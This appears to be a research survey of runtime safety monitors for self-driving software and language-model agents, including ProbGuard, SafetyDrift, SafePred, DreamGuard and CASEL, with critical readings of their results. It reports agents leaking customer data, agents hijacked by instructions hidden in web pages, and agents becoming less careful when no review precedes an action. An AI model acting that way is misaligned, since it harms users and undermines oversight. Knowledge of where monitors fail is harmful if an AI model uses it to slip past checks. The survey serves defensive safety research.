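Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the recall affected 950 vehicles and concerned how the software behaved after a collision. Cruise stated that with the update the taxi would have remained stationary after the collision on 2 October. The update corrects the fallback manoeuvre, but the taxi could still have hit the woman.

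California had already suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers, partly because the company had not clearly explained the dragging to the regulator. Without the vehicle's full recording, the crash looked like an unavoidable collision caused by someone else, so an investigation depends on the company releasing its data.

### Investigations in 2026

Two investigations of Waymo's cars concern the same tasks in less extreme situations. In early 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. According to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026), investigators preliminarily found that the software detected the child and braked hard, greatly reducing the taxi's speed before impact. They found no evidence of speeding but were still examining how automated systems anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians,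 so any failure would probably lie in projection rather than detection.

The other investigation involves no crash. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its warning lights on, because children may be crossing. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, after Texas officials said its cars had passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year.

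On 12 January 2026, an automated car in Austin again passed a school bus that had its stop arms extended. The NTSB reports that the car had stopped and prompted a remote agent in Michigan for help, then drove on after the agent wrongly answered "No". The Austin radio station Talk1370 reported another case on 25 March, in which children were boarding.

A system that considers only objects in the car's path would detect no danger in these scenes. The danger is that a child might step out from behind the bus, and the stop arm is evidence of that risk. Observation therefore has to include the bus's signals, whether software or a person interprets them.

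These incidents do not appear in Waymo's injury statistics because nobody was hurt. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, and a comparison with human drivers would need the same information for those drivers. On 12 January, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo.

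## Markov-chain monitors tested on driving software and on language-model agents

Developers can assess the risk of a language-model agent from records of its runs, since an agent that handles files and emails has no speed or braking distance from which to calculate danger. They can count how often one kind of situation leads to another and use the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A runtime monitor can then estimate how likely the present state is to lead to an unsafe one, and intervene before it does.

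Two projects have tested such monitors. ProbGuard, first published in 2025 as Pro2Guard and revised in 2026, applies one method to both driving software and household agents. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a similar method to agents that do office and computer work.

### From recorded runs to a probability

A Markov chain needs a manageable number of states, but a car's position and speed can take practically any value. ProbGuard therefore uses predicate abstraction, which describes each situation by a few predicates, statements that are either true or false. For a kitchen agent that must not heat metal, the predicates "a fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on" are enough. They give four states, and the state in which both are true is unsafe.

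Suppose engineers record 100 runs. In 20 runs the agent puts a fork in the microwave while it is off, in 10 it turns on the empty microwave, and in 70 it finishes without doing either. In 12 of the 20 it then turns the microwave on, and in 1 of the 10 it adds a fork. The estimated probability of reaching the unsafe state is 60 per cent once the fork is inside and 10 per cent once the empty microwave is running. At the start of a run it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.13, or 13 per cent.

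States can also recur, for example if the agent takes the fork out again. The software then solves one equation for each state:

p(s) = Σ P(s → s′) p(s′)

Here p(s) is the probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state from s, P(s → s′) is the estimated probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. p is 1 for the unsafe state and 0 for a safe end state. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe, 1 − p, falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the kitchen monitor intervenes once the fork is inside the microwave, and with 90 per cent it intervenes before the agent has done anything.

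Recordings miss rare events, so ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every physically or logically possible transition, but not to impossible ones, such as a cooked potato becoming raw. If the constant is 1 and engineers have observed 50 departures from a state with three possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/53, or about 2 per cent. ReSonAte corrects its barrier failure rates in a similar way. With both methods, the constant can affect the estimate more than the data does in a rarely visited state.

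When the risk is too high, ProbGuard can ask the user for approval or carry out a fixed action, such as halting the agent or slowing the car. It can also prompt the language model again, describing the state and why it looks dangerous, so that the model can choose a different action.

### Warnings before traffic violations

ProbGuard was tested in simulated traffic on Apollo, an open-source driving system, using predicates taken from formal versions of traffic laws. One rule requires a car to slow to less than 0.5 km/h within two time steps when the light is yellow and a stop line is close ahead. This rule gives three predicates, for the colour of the light, the stop line and the speed.

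A Markov chain of this kind has no clock, so it cannot represent a condition such as "within two time steps". The developers had the software check whether the car had broken the law in the previous 100 time steps and store the answer as an extra predicate. They learned a separate chain for each scenario from 30 traces (recorded runs).

The 2025 version gives the following warning times. The monitor warns when the probability of a violation reaches the limit, so a lower limit is more cautious.

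| What the monitor had to predict | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of law 38 (traffic lights) | 15.84 s | 1.00 s | No warning |
| Breach of law 51, scenario A | 15.16 s | 0.01 s | No warning |
| Breach of law 51, scenario B | 21.07 s | 6.04 s | No warning |
| Breach of law 51, scenario C | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | No warning |
| Breach of law 53 | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | No warning |
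| Collision during a left turn | 23.87 s | 1.76 s | 0.35 s |
| Collision, another scenario | 38.66 s | 23.02 s | No warning |

Some of these warning times are far longer than a time-to-collision formula could give, but the left turn shows why a long warning is not always informative. When nobody with right of way is ahead, the developers estimate the collision probability in that scenario at 47 per cent if the car is almost stationary and 42 per cent if it is moving. The estimate is 57 per cent when the car is moving towards an oncoming vehicle that has right of way.

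With a limit of 0.3, all of these states trigger a warning, including the one in which the car is waiting with a clear road. The 23.87-second lead time therefore probably reflects how long the scenario lasted. With a limit of 0.5, only the approach to an oncoming vehicle triggers a warning, 1.76 seconds before the collision. The actual mistake triggers this later warning, and a turning car can usually stop in that time.

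The developers suggest that the waiting car has the higher risk because something may be hidden from view. The difference could also be due to chance. If an estimate near 45 per cent comes from 30 independent runs, its standard error is about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the two values.

The scenarios also came from a search for situations in which Apollo breaks the law, so violations were far more common than on an ordinary drive. A monitor that warns early in every such scenario could warn just as often on drives with no violation. The 2026 revision reports false alarms, and the longest advance warning it achieves without any is 15.84 seconds. The 38.66-second warning requires a stricter setting.

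For comparison, the developers used *REDriver* (2024), which enforces traffic laws on Apollo by measuring how close the planned trajectory comes to breaking a formalised law and altering the plan when the margin becomes too small. On one traffic-light rule, it raised the share of runs that complied by 35 percentage points. This method cannot predict anything beyond the end of the planned trajectory, whereas a chain can link the present state to a violation half a minute away. However, REDriver's calculation shows which part of the movement to change, while a high probability from a chain only shows that cars in similar states often went on to break the law.

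### How many runs a guarantee needs

ProbGuard formally guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state is within a chosen error of the true one. The guarantee requires enough observed departures from every state. In the developers' example, the chain has 10 states, the permitted error is 5 percentage points and the confidence is 99 per cent. Engineers then need about 1,087 observed departures from a state whose most common successor follows 20 per cent of the time.

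The revised proof is stricter because small errors in individual transitions can add up along a long path. It divides the permitted error by a factor that measures this amplification. The required number of observations grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an amplification factor of 10 requires at least 100 times as much data.

The probabilities estimated in the driving tests have no proven error bound. A state just before a violation may occur in only a few of 30 runs, and successive moments of one run are too similar to count as independent evidence.

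The proof also assumes that a true Markov chain over the chosen predicates governs the system's behaviour, a limitation that more data would not remove. If an oncoming car's speed matters and no predicate records it, the estimates will converge to an average over fast and slow cars, and the monitor will overestimate the risk from one group and underestimate it from the other. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves that its learned monitors converge to an ideal monitor, and they were more accurate than monitors without a model in its experiments. This result makes learning from data more trustworthy, but someone still has to decide what the model represents.

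Computation time is less of a problem. Calculating the probability from scratch took about 430 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels more than 6 metres. Because the chain does not change during a run, the developers calculated and stored the probabilities for all states beforehand, which cut the time to between 5 and 28 milliseconds.

### Household agents

The tests with language-model agents used simulated household tasks, in which a model chose actions such as opening, picking up and switching on objects. ProbGuard's developers ran each configuration five times without a monitor, with their monitor, and with AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules that intervenes when a violation is imminent. A run could both complete its task and enter an unsafe state.

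| Monitor | Runs with an unsafe state | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, halting at a risk of 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, halting at 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, halting at 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, prompting the model again at 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Prompting the model again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the completions the agent achieved without a monitor. Halting the agent at the same limit reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent but kept only about 18 per cent. Since 41 per cent of unmonitored runs became unsafe, many tasks must have had an estimated risk above 10 per cent from the start, so the monitor probably halted many runs before the agent made a mistake.

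Results were mixed compared with the hand-written rules of AgentSpec, which halved unsafe behaviour without reducing completions. Halting at 0.5 or 0.7 was worse than AgentSpec on both measures. Prompting again at 0.1 gave 5.7 fewer unsafe runs per 100 than AgentSpec, but also 11.6 fewer completions, some of which may have been unsafe. Prediction seems most useful when the response is mild, because a wrong prediction then adds one exchange with the model instead of ending the task.

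ProbGuard also avoids some of the work of writing rules, because its developers generated the probability limits automatically from the benchmark's descriptions of unsafe states. They still had to define the predicates for each domain and learn a chain for each task, so monitoring a household robot on a new chore would first require new recordings.

### Software agents without hand-written predicates

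ProbGuard's 2025 tests left out email, calendar and banking agents because its developers considered the available benchmarks too predictable, with fixed goals and surroundings that varied little. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues applied a version of ProbGuard to recordings of customer-service and programming agents. They had no hand-written predicates for these agents, so the states were little more than the type of the latest action, such as "search" or "edit".

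The task was to rank runs that would fail above runs that would succeed. ProbGuard's average AUC was 0.641, where 0.5 is random, even though the researchers reported its best result from 20 settings on each dataset. Their own method scored 0.817. It learns from successful runs how probable each action is after the previous one, and treats improbable actions as a sign of trouble. It gives a graded score at every step, whereas ProbGuard's output was yes or no.

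The researchers made this comparison themselves, and it measured task failure, which is different from harm. An agent can give up on a software bug without causing harm, or complete a report by emailing confidential data. Still, the result fits the household tests, where the safety knowledge was in the predicates because someone had decided that forks and microwaves mattered.

A warning sign that works for every task is also hard to find. In one set of programming runs, failing agents looped about twice as often as successful ones (54.8 loops against 25.3). On web-browsing tasks, successful agents looped more (9.9 against 6.4), presumably because exploring a website involves going back and forth. A chain learned from programmers' tools would therefore give wrong results for a browsing agent.

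### SafetyDrift's state

SafetyDrift uses a hand-designed state for software. Dhodapkar and Pishori consider an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It searches a database, reads customers' emails, saves a working file and sends a message. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak customer data if the message contains that data in raw form.

The state records three things:

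- **Data exposure** is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-step scale from none to credentials such as passwords.
- **Tool escalation** is the most powerful type of tool it has used, from reading files through writing files and running code to using the network.
- **Reversibility** is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

Data exposure and tool escalation can only stay the same or rise, because an agent cannot undo having read a password. The three scales give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination to one of five levels: SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL or VIOLATED. For example, reading sensitive data is MILD, reading credentials is ELEVATED, and reading credentials combined with running code is CRITICAL. Sensitive data combined with network use and an irreversible action is VIOLATED, and an agent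 that reaches this level stays there.

To estimate the transitions, Dhodapkar and Pishori designed 40 tasks, 10 each in data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model carried them out in a simulated environment, producing 357 traces with 2,947 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85 per cent of the steps, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. The table gives the per-step transition probabilities estimated from the 285 training traces.

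| Present level | SAFE next | MILD next | ELEVATED next | CRITICAL next | VIOLATED next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| MILD | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ELEVATED | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRITICAL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

An agent at MILD can reach a violation within two steps in three main ways. It can do so in one step (0.13), stay at MILD and then reach a violation (0.74 × 0.13 ≈ 0.096), or move to ELEVATED and then reach a violation (0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.009). These probabilities add up to about 23.5 per cent. The same method works for longer horizons, and Dhodapkar and Pishori report a probability of 46.3 per cent within five steps.

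From CRITICAL, the figure for five steps is only 29.5 per cent. The level that sounds worse appears safer because the table mixes different kinds of task. Agents at MILD were disproportionately doing communication tasks, which usually end with an email, while agents at CRITICAL came from all four categories. The same level therefore meant different things in different tasks, and Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain for each category.

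### Points of no return

The probability of a violation within five steps differed sharply between the separate chains. In research and communication, it was 85.1 per cent from MILD and 96.9 per cent from ELEVATED. In data handling it was between 56 and 67 per cent from every level, and in system administration and debugging it stayed below 5 per cent. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a point of no return if this probability exceeds 85 per cent, so only the research and communication tasks had such states.

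MILD marks the point from which a violation usually follows within five steps. It doesn't identify a decision that made the violation inevitable, although the term suggests that the agent could still have avoided it before that point. All 100 communication traces ended in a violation, so on this evidence an agent that had just started was equally certain to violate eventually.

Finding such a decision requires running the agent again from intermediate points. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports 15,576 such continuations from 47 failed runs, about 331 per run. If many continuations from one step succeed and almost none from a later step do, the task was lost between those two steps. The researchers also asked language models to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of 188 answers pointed to the decisive step, and 43 named a step after the task was lost.

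Repeated runs thus give much stronger evidence than a threshold on a fitted Markov chain or a model's assessment. But they are only possible where developers can restore the starting conditions each time, as in a test environment, so they can't be used to check real actions such as sending an email.

### What the detection rate measures

SafetyDrift's monitor classifies each proposed action, updates the state and uses the Markov chain for that category of task to look up the probability of a violation. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the monitor can block the action, warn the agent or ask a person. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with other monitors on 72 test traces, 38 of which contained a violation.

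| Monitor | Violating traces detected | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also receives the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift warned of violations 3.7 steps in advance on average and needed less than a microsecond per step, compared with about 0.6 seconds for a language model. Even with only 72 traces, the difference in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval is 83 to 99 per cent for SafetyDrift and reaches at most 72 per cent for the better of the two model judges.

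However, the type of task may explain the whole result. Violations occurred in all 100 communication traces and 80 of 100 data-handling traces, but in only 6 of the 157 others. A test set with the same mix would contain 20 communication traces, all violating; 20 data-handling traces, 16 of them violating; and 32 others, 2 of them violating. These add up to the reported 38 violating and 34 safe traces.

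A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without observing what the agent did, would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7 per cent) and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe traces (11.8 per cent). SafetyDrift's scores are the same. The Markov chain may still help to time the warning, but these results give no evidence that it can distinguish a dangerous data-handling run from a harmless one. A monitor would be most valuable for catching the two violations that the rule would miss, because they occurred in task types that were usually safe.

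The other monitors did not know how often each type of task had ended in a violation. A fairer test would give the language model these frequencies, or compare all monitors within a single type of task.

The labels also favour SafetyDrift because they depend on which tools the agent used and which files it read, not on what it wrote. If an agent reads customer records and emails a properly anonymised summary, the trace counts as a violation, so a language model that read the email and correctly judged it harmless would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the labels may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

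The rules can record a leak when nothing has left the computer. If an agent reads a sensitive file, fetches a public web page and then permanently deletes a temporary file, the rules assign it to the VIOLATED state because it has combined sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action.

Each task ran 5 to 10 times, and the split into training and test traces balanced categories and outcomes but not tasks. Most test traces probably came from tasks that also appeared in training, so the test provides little evidence about new tasks. In a small check with Claude Haiku as the agent, 19 traces had similar violation rates. This suggests that tasks and tools matter more than the model. Cho and colleagues similarly found that one map of possible action sequences fitted customer-service runs by four different models. The Haiku result also suggests that the estimates will not transfer to a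 company whose agents have different tools.

### Why every agent violates in the end

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent would eventually violate safety if it ran indefinitely without supervision. This follows from the chain's design, in which levels never go down, each has some chance of going up, and a run can end only in the VIOLATED state. With a 7 per cent chance of a violation at every step, the probability of having avoided one is about 70 per cent after 5 steps, 3 per cent after 50 and practically zero after 200.

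Real agents finish their tasks, and the traces averaged 8.3 steps. Of the 357 traces, 186 (52 per cent) contained a violation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how reliably agents complete tasks, uses a chain with two end states, success and failure. If an agent has a 7 per cent chance of failing and a 13 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, it eventually fails with probability 0.07/(0.07 + 0.13) = 35 per cent. Adding a state for finished tasks to a safety monitor would replace its prediction of a certain violation with a probability that engineers could compare with recorded runs.

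Dhodapkar and Pishori recognise that the long-run result applies only to agents that never stop, and their monitor uses the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps. Even over a few steps, a model that leaves out the end of a task can make a nearly finished agent look more dangerous than it is.

### What replaces position and speed

A car's current position, speed and heading capture nearly everything about its past that affects where it can be a second from now. A Markov chain's states need the same property, and states defined by a list of predicates have it only if the designers chose the right predicates.

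SafetyDrift's state does not fully have the Markov property, as a statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the present one (p < 0.001). The chain predicted the next level correctly in 75.3 per cent of cases, compared with 81.6 per cent when it also used the previous level and 83.6 per cent when it used the previous two. A monitor using the previous level had the same detection and false-alarm rates as one using only the present level, so Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler monitor. The rates would also be the same if the category of the task decided nearly every alarm.

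*PROACT-Agent* (2026) argues more generally that the latest observation alone is not enough to decide whether an agent should continue. Keeping a record of the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool answers part of this objection. But SafetyDrift puts two agents in the same state if both have read customer emails and written a file, even if one file contains a summary and the other contains every customer's address. Emailing the second file would be far worse. A predicate for "the file contains personal data" would separate the two agents.

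Such a predicate depends on a detector that can fail. Engineers can often express a car's sensor errors in centimetres and enlarge the safety margin, but a detector for personal data misclassifies some files outright. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks a policy when the policy's checks are unreliable. The bound holds even if the checks tend to fail together.

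If two detectors each miss personal data in 5 per cent of cases, and a leak requires both to miss it, the bound is 5 per cent, not the 0.25 per cent it would be if the detectors failed independently. In tests with agents that used a command line or other tools, the method still balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods. As with the barriers in ReSonAte, the bound is only as accurate as the error rates that engineers enter for each detector.

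Nobody has yet shown that the resulting probabilities are calibrated for software agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that ProbGuard was the only study it included that treats safety as a probability, and it lists calibrated uncertainty as an open problem. Testing SafetyDrift's calibration would require running agents on new communication tasks, noting when each one reached MILD, and checking whether about 85 per cent of the agents that reached it violated the policy within the next five steps. People would have to read the emails to decide which ones really leaked something.

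## Learned predictors and consequence scores for tool calls

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard respond only to features that someone wrote into their states, such as whether an agent has read sensitive data. Developers can avoid some of the work of defining these features by having a model predict a tool call's consequences. They can instead estimate how likely the call is to be wrong and how much damage it would do if it were.

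### Look-ahead by a language model

A world model predicts the state that will follow from a given state and action. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), one would help with tool calls because each call changes databases and services that the agent cannot observe directly, and a prediction lets the agent examine the likely result before making the call. The simplest way to get a world model for software is to prompt a language model to predict what will happen next.

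*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's system version of Python to get a Python project running. This solves the immediate problem, but other programs depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A guard that judges only the current step would probably allow the upgrade.

SafePred gives a language model the task, the current screen, the proposed action, the latest steps, the agent's plan and a list of safety policies. The model predicts the action's immediate effect and its effect on the rest of the task, for example whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can remove. The model also lists the policies the action would break, and a fixed rule converts this list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives the explanation and revises its action and plan. SafePred doesn't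 simulate the later steps one by one, because errors would accumulate.

On the OS-Harm benchmark of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of runs that complied with the policies from 87 to 99 per cent. On WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages, that share rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent. Task success also rose, from 22 to 35 per cent on OS-Harm and from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent on WASP.

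There is much less evidence about delayed harm. The percentages for OS-Harm are consistent with 44 tasks that carry long-term risks, and the unguarded agent already complied in 41 of them, so SafePred improved compliance in only three. The paper gives a success rate of 35 per cent for these 44 tasks, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the 24 successes in the other 56 tasks from the total of 35 leaves 11 successes in the 44, compared with 10 without a guard.

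*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) runs the predictor on the server that supplies an agent's tools. A fine-tuned language model predicts the state after each proposed call and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. The server blocks calls that lead to an unsafe state. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but some available tool could cause a disaster, so the server removes that tool from the list it offers next. For example, if an agent with administrator access can no longer switch off the firewall, it may instead open only the ports it needs.

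ToolEmu is a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP raised the safety score there from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered the usefulness score from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but usefulness fell more, from 0.54 to 0.42. The training data used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, two of the three test benchmarks, so these scores are weak evidence of how SafeMCP performs with unfamiliar tools. Wang and colleagues list transfer to new domains as an open problem.

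### How much the predictions contribute

A guard can improve safety just by obstructing the agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares agents without predictions, agents that could choose to consult a world model, and agents whose actions had to pass the world model's check. The table gives results on digital office workflows, with scores out of 100. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, files and the flow of information.

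| Agent's model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional | Safety, enforced | Completion, no prediction | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforced checks made all four agents safer here, but the agents used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On simulated household tasks, they used about three times as many tokens, and only Gemini clearly benefited. The share of its runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20 to 33 per cent, while the other three agents' shares fell.

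Optional predictions helped little, partly because agents seldom asked for them. Agents consulted the world model in 25 to 47 per cent of office runs and in at most 16 per cent of household runs. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also reports that agents seldom consult a world model, and that more capable agents do so less often.

The forecasts were also unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues checked them against recorded runs, several models missed far more risks when predicting later steps than when predicting the next one, even where their overall accuracy held steady. Accuracy is a poor guide when few steps are risky. If 5 per cent of steps are risky, a predictor that always predicts "safe" is 95 per cent accurate but misses every risk.

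Zhao and colleagues then replaced the explanation in the Qwen agent's feedback with irrelevant text, which raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered completion by 10.5. This suggests that the explanations helped the agent finish its work more than they helped it stay safe. It does not show that the prediction was useless, because the risk judgement that decided whether to block an action stayed the same.

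Reversing the guard's judgements, so that it blocked what it had rated safe, gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that can do almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

In another condition, the guard ran each action in a copy of the environment and used the real result instead of a forecast. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with forecasts. Better one-step predictions would therefore probably not help much on this benchmark, because an action can pass its own check and still make a later violation possible.

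### DreamGuard's two scores

Asking a large model about every action is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small recurrent network, which carries a memory of fixed size from step to step, so the computation per action doesn't grow with the length of the run. *DreamGuard* first passes the instruction, latest observation and proposed action through a language model to obtain embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The network then predicts what its memory will contain after the action. This prediction is also a list of numbers, so people can't read it as a description of the future.

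Two further networks score the predicted state. One estimates the immediate hazard, the probability that this action would itself cause harm, and the other estimates accumulating risk. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. Only the link exposes the file, but the earlier steps make the exposure possible.

Lin and colleagues first trained the recurrent network to predict the embedding of the next observation, then trained the scores on labelled runs. For accumulating risk, the target value is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and 0 earlier. DreamGuard smooths this score over time in two ways and combines the results with the immediate hazard:

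S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂e)(1 − w₃r)

In this formula, h is the immediate hazard, e is a long-running average of the accumulating risk, r is its average over the latest steps, and the w's are weights. With weights of 1 and values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, S is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.66, so several weak signs can produce a high score. DreamGuard blocks the action if h passes one threshold and holds it for a cautious response if S passes another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using only safe runs, so that few safe runs would trigger an alarm.

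DreamGuard was trained on traces from SafetyDrift and used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, which mostly test immediate hazards such as hidden instructions and data theft.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
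| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

The average check takes 25 milliseconds, which is short enough to run one on every call. SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check in the same tests.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, with an average lead of 3.63 steps. The percentages fit a test set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, which would mean it flagged 26 of the unsafe runs, all of them early. This may not show foresight, because DreamGuard receives the task's instruction, and the type of task predicts nearly every violation in SafetyDrift's own data. It could have learned which types of task end in violations.

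The comparison with other guards is also uncertain, because their timing figures are consistent with a total of 31 unsafe runs rather than 27. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened early in 34.8 per cent of unsafe runs, compared with 48.4 per cent for TRACES, a competing guard.

Tests that removed parts of the world model give better evidence for it. When Lin and colleagues had DreamGuard score its current memory instead of the predicted one, its false alarm rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent, while DreamGuard flagged about as many unsafe runs. Without the recurrent memory, it flagged every unsafe run but also 73.7 per cent of the safe ones.

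### A live test with 100 cases

Recorded runs cannot show what an agent does after a guard stops it. Lin and colleagues therefore connected several guards to an agent based on GPT-5.1 and ran it with simulated tools on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases from ASSE-Security.

| Guard | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
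| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard handled 72.92 per cent of the unsafe cases safely, compared with 18.75 per cent without a guard. This is a large improvement, although it still failed on 13 unsafe cases. With DreamGuard, the agent completed 90.38 per cent of the harmless tasks, only two fewer tasks than without a guard. DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard is three cases, which could be due to chance.

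SafePred did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. The agent, tasks and policies all differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a guard's score on one benchmark is evidently a weak predictor of its score on another. DreamGuard also offers no safe replacement for an action it stops, whereas SafePred tries to suggest one through its feedback.

### Scoring consequences without predicting a state

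*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bases its checks on how likely a tool call is to be wrong and how serious the consequence would be. A search and a bank transfer may each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, but the agent can repeat the search, whereas the transferred money may be gone. CASEL multiplies the probability of error by a consequence score between 0 and 1, which gives a simple form of the expected severity that motion planners use.

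Zhang and colleagues propose deriving the failure probability from a confidence score calibrated on held-out data. For the consequence, engineers assign each tool a severity in advance, based on factors such as its privileges and the sensitivity of its data. The software scales this severity by the size of the call, such as the amount of money or the number of records, without needing to predict what the database will contain afterwards.

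Reversibility then determines which checks are possible. An agent can try a reversible edit in a sandbox, a separate copy where mistakes do no harm. It cannot do this with an irreversible payment, so that may have to go to a person. Any call can go through verification, such as a second model's review. For each available option, CASEL calculates

cost = γpc + 0.02k + 0.015q

and chooses the lowest. Here p is the failure probability, c the consequence, γ the share of failures that remains after the check, k the computing cost and q the burden on people. The simulation assumes that 42 per cent of failures survive verification, 15 per cent survive a sandbox and 4 per cent survive human approval. For three invented calls, each with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the costs are:

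| Call | Consequence | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a database | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | Not available | Not available |
| Edit a document | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | **0.05** | Not available |
| Send a payment | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Not available | **0.06** |

CASEL would run the search, try the edit in a sandbox and refer the payment to a person. A gate based only on uncertainty would treat all three the same way.

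Agents do not always make this distinction themselves. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models by changing one feature of a scenario at a time, such as the number of people affected or whether anyone could undo the action. When they removed the review before an action took effect, 52.3 per cent of the cases that a model had previously handled safely became unsafe. Many agents evidently do not become more careful when nobody will review their actions first, which is a good reason to score consequences outside the agent.

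### What the CASEL simulation found

Zhang and colleagues simulated 6,000 runs of 20 actions each and repeated this with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as harmful if an action with a consequence score of at least 0.45 failed. Every method in the table, apart from the runs without checks, used the same average amount of computation.

| Method | Harmful runs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
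| No checks | 32.76% | 0% |
| Check the most uncertain actions | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Check the highest probability × consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget per run | 11.82% | 4.3% |

CASEL had half as many harmful runs as the uncertainty gate, which uses many of its checks on harmless searches. The simple product gate had slightly fewer still but sent 45 per cent more actions to a person, about 2.5 per run instead of 1.7. Whether the improvement justifies the extra requests depends on how carefully people review them. Someone who approves dozens an hour may stop reading them, but the simulation sets the share of errors caught at 96 per cent however many requests arrive.

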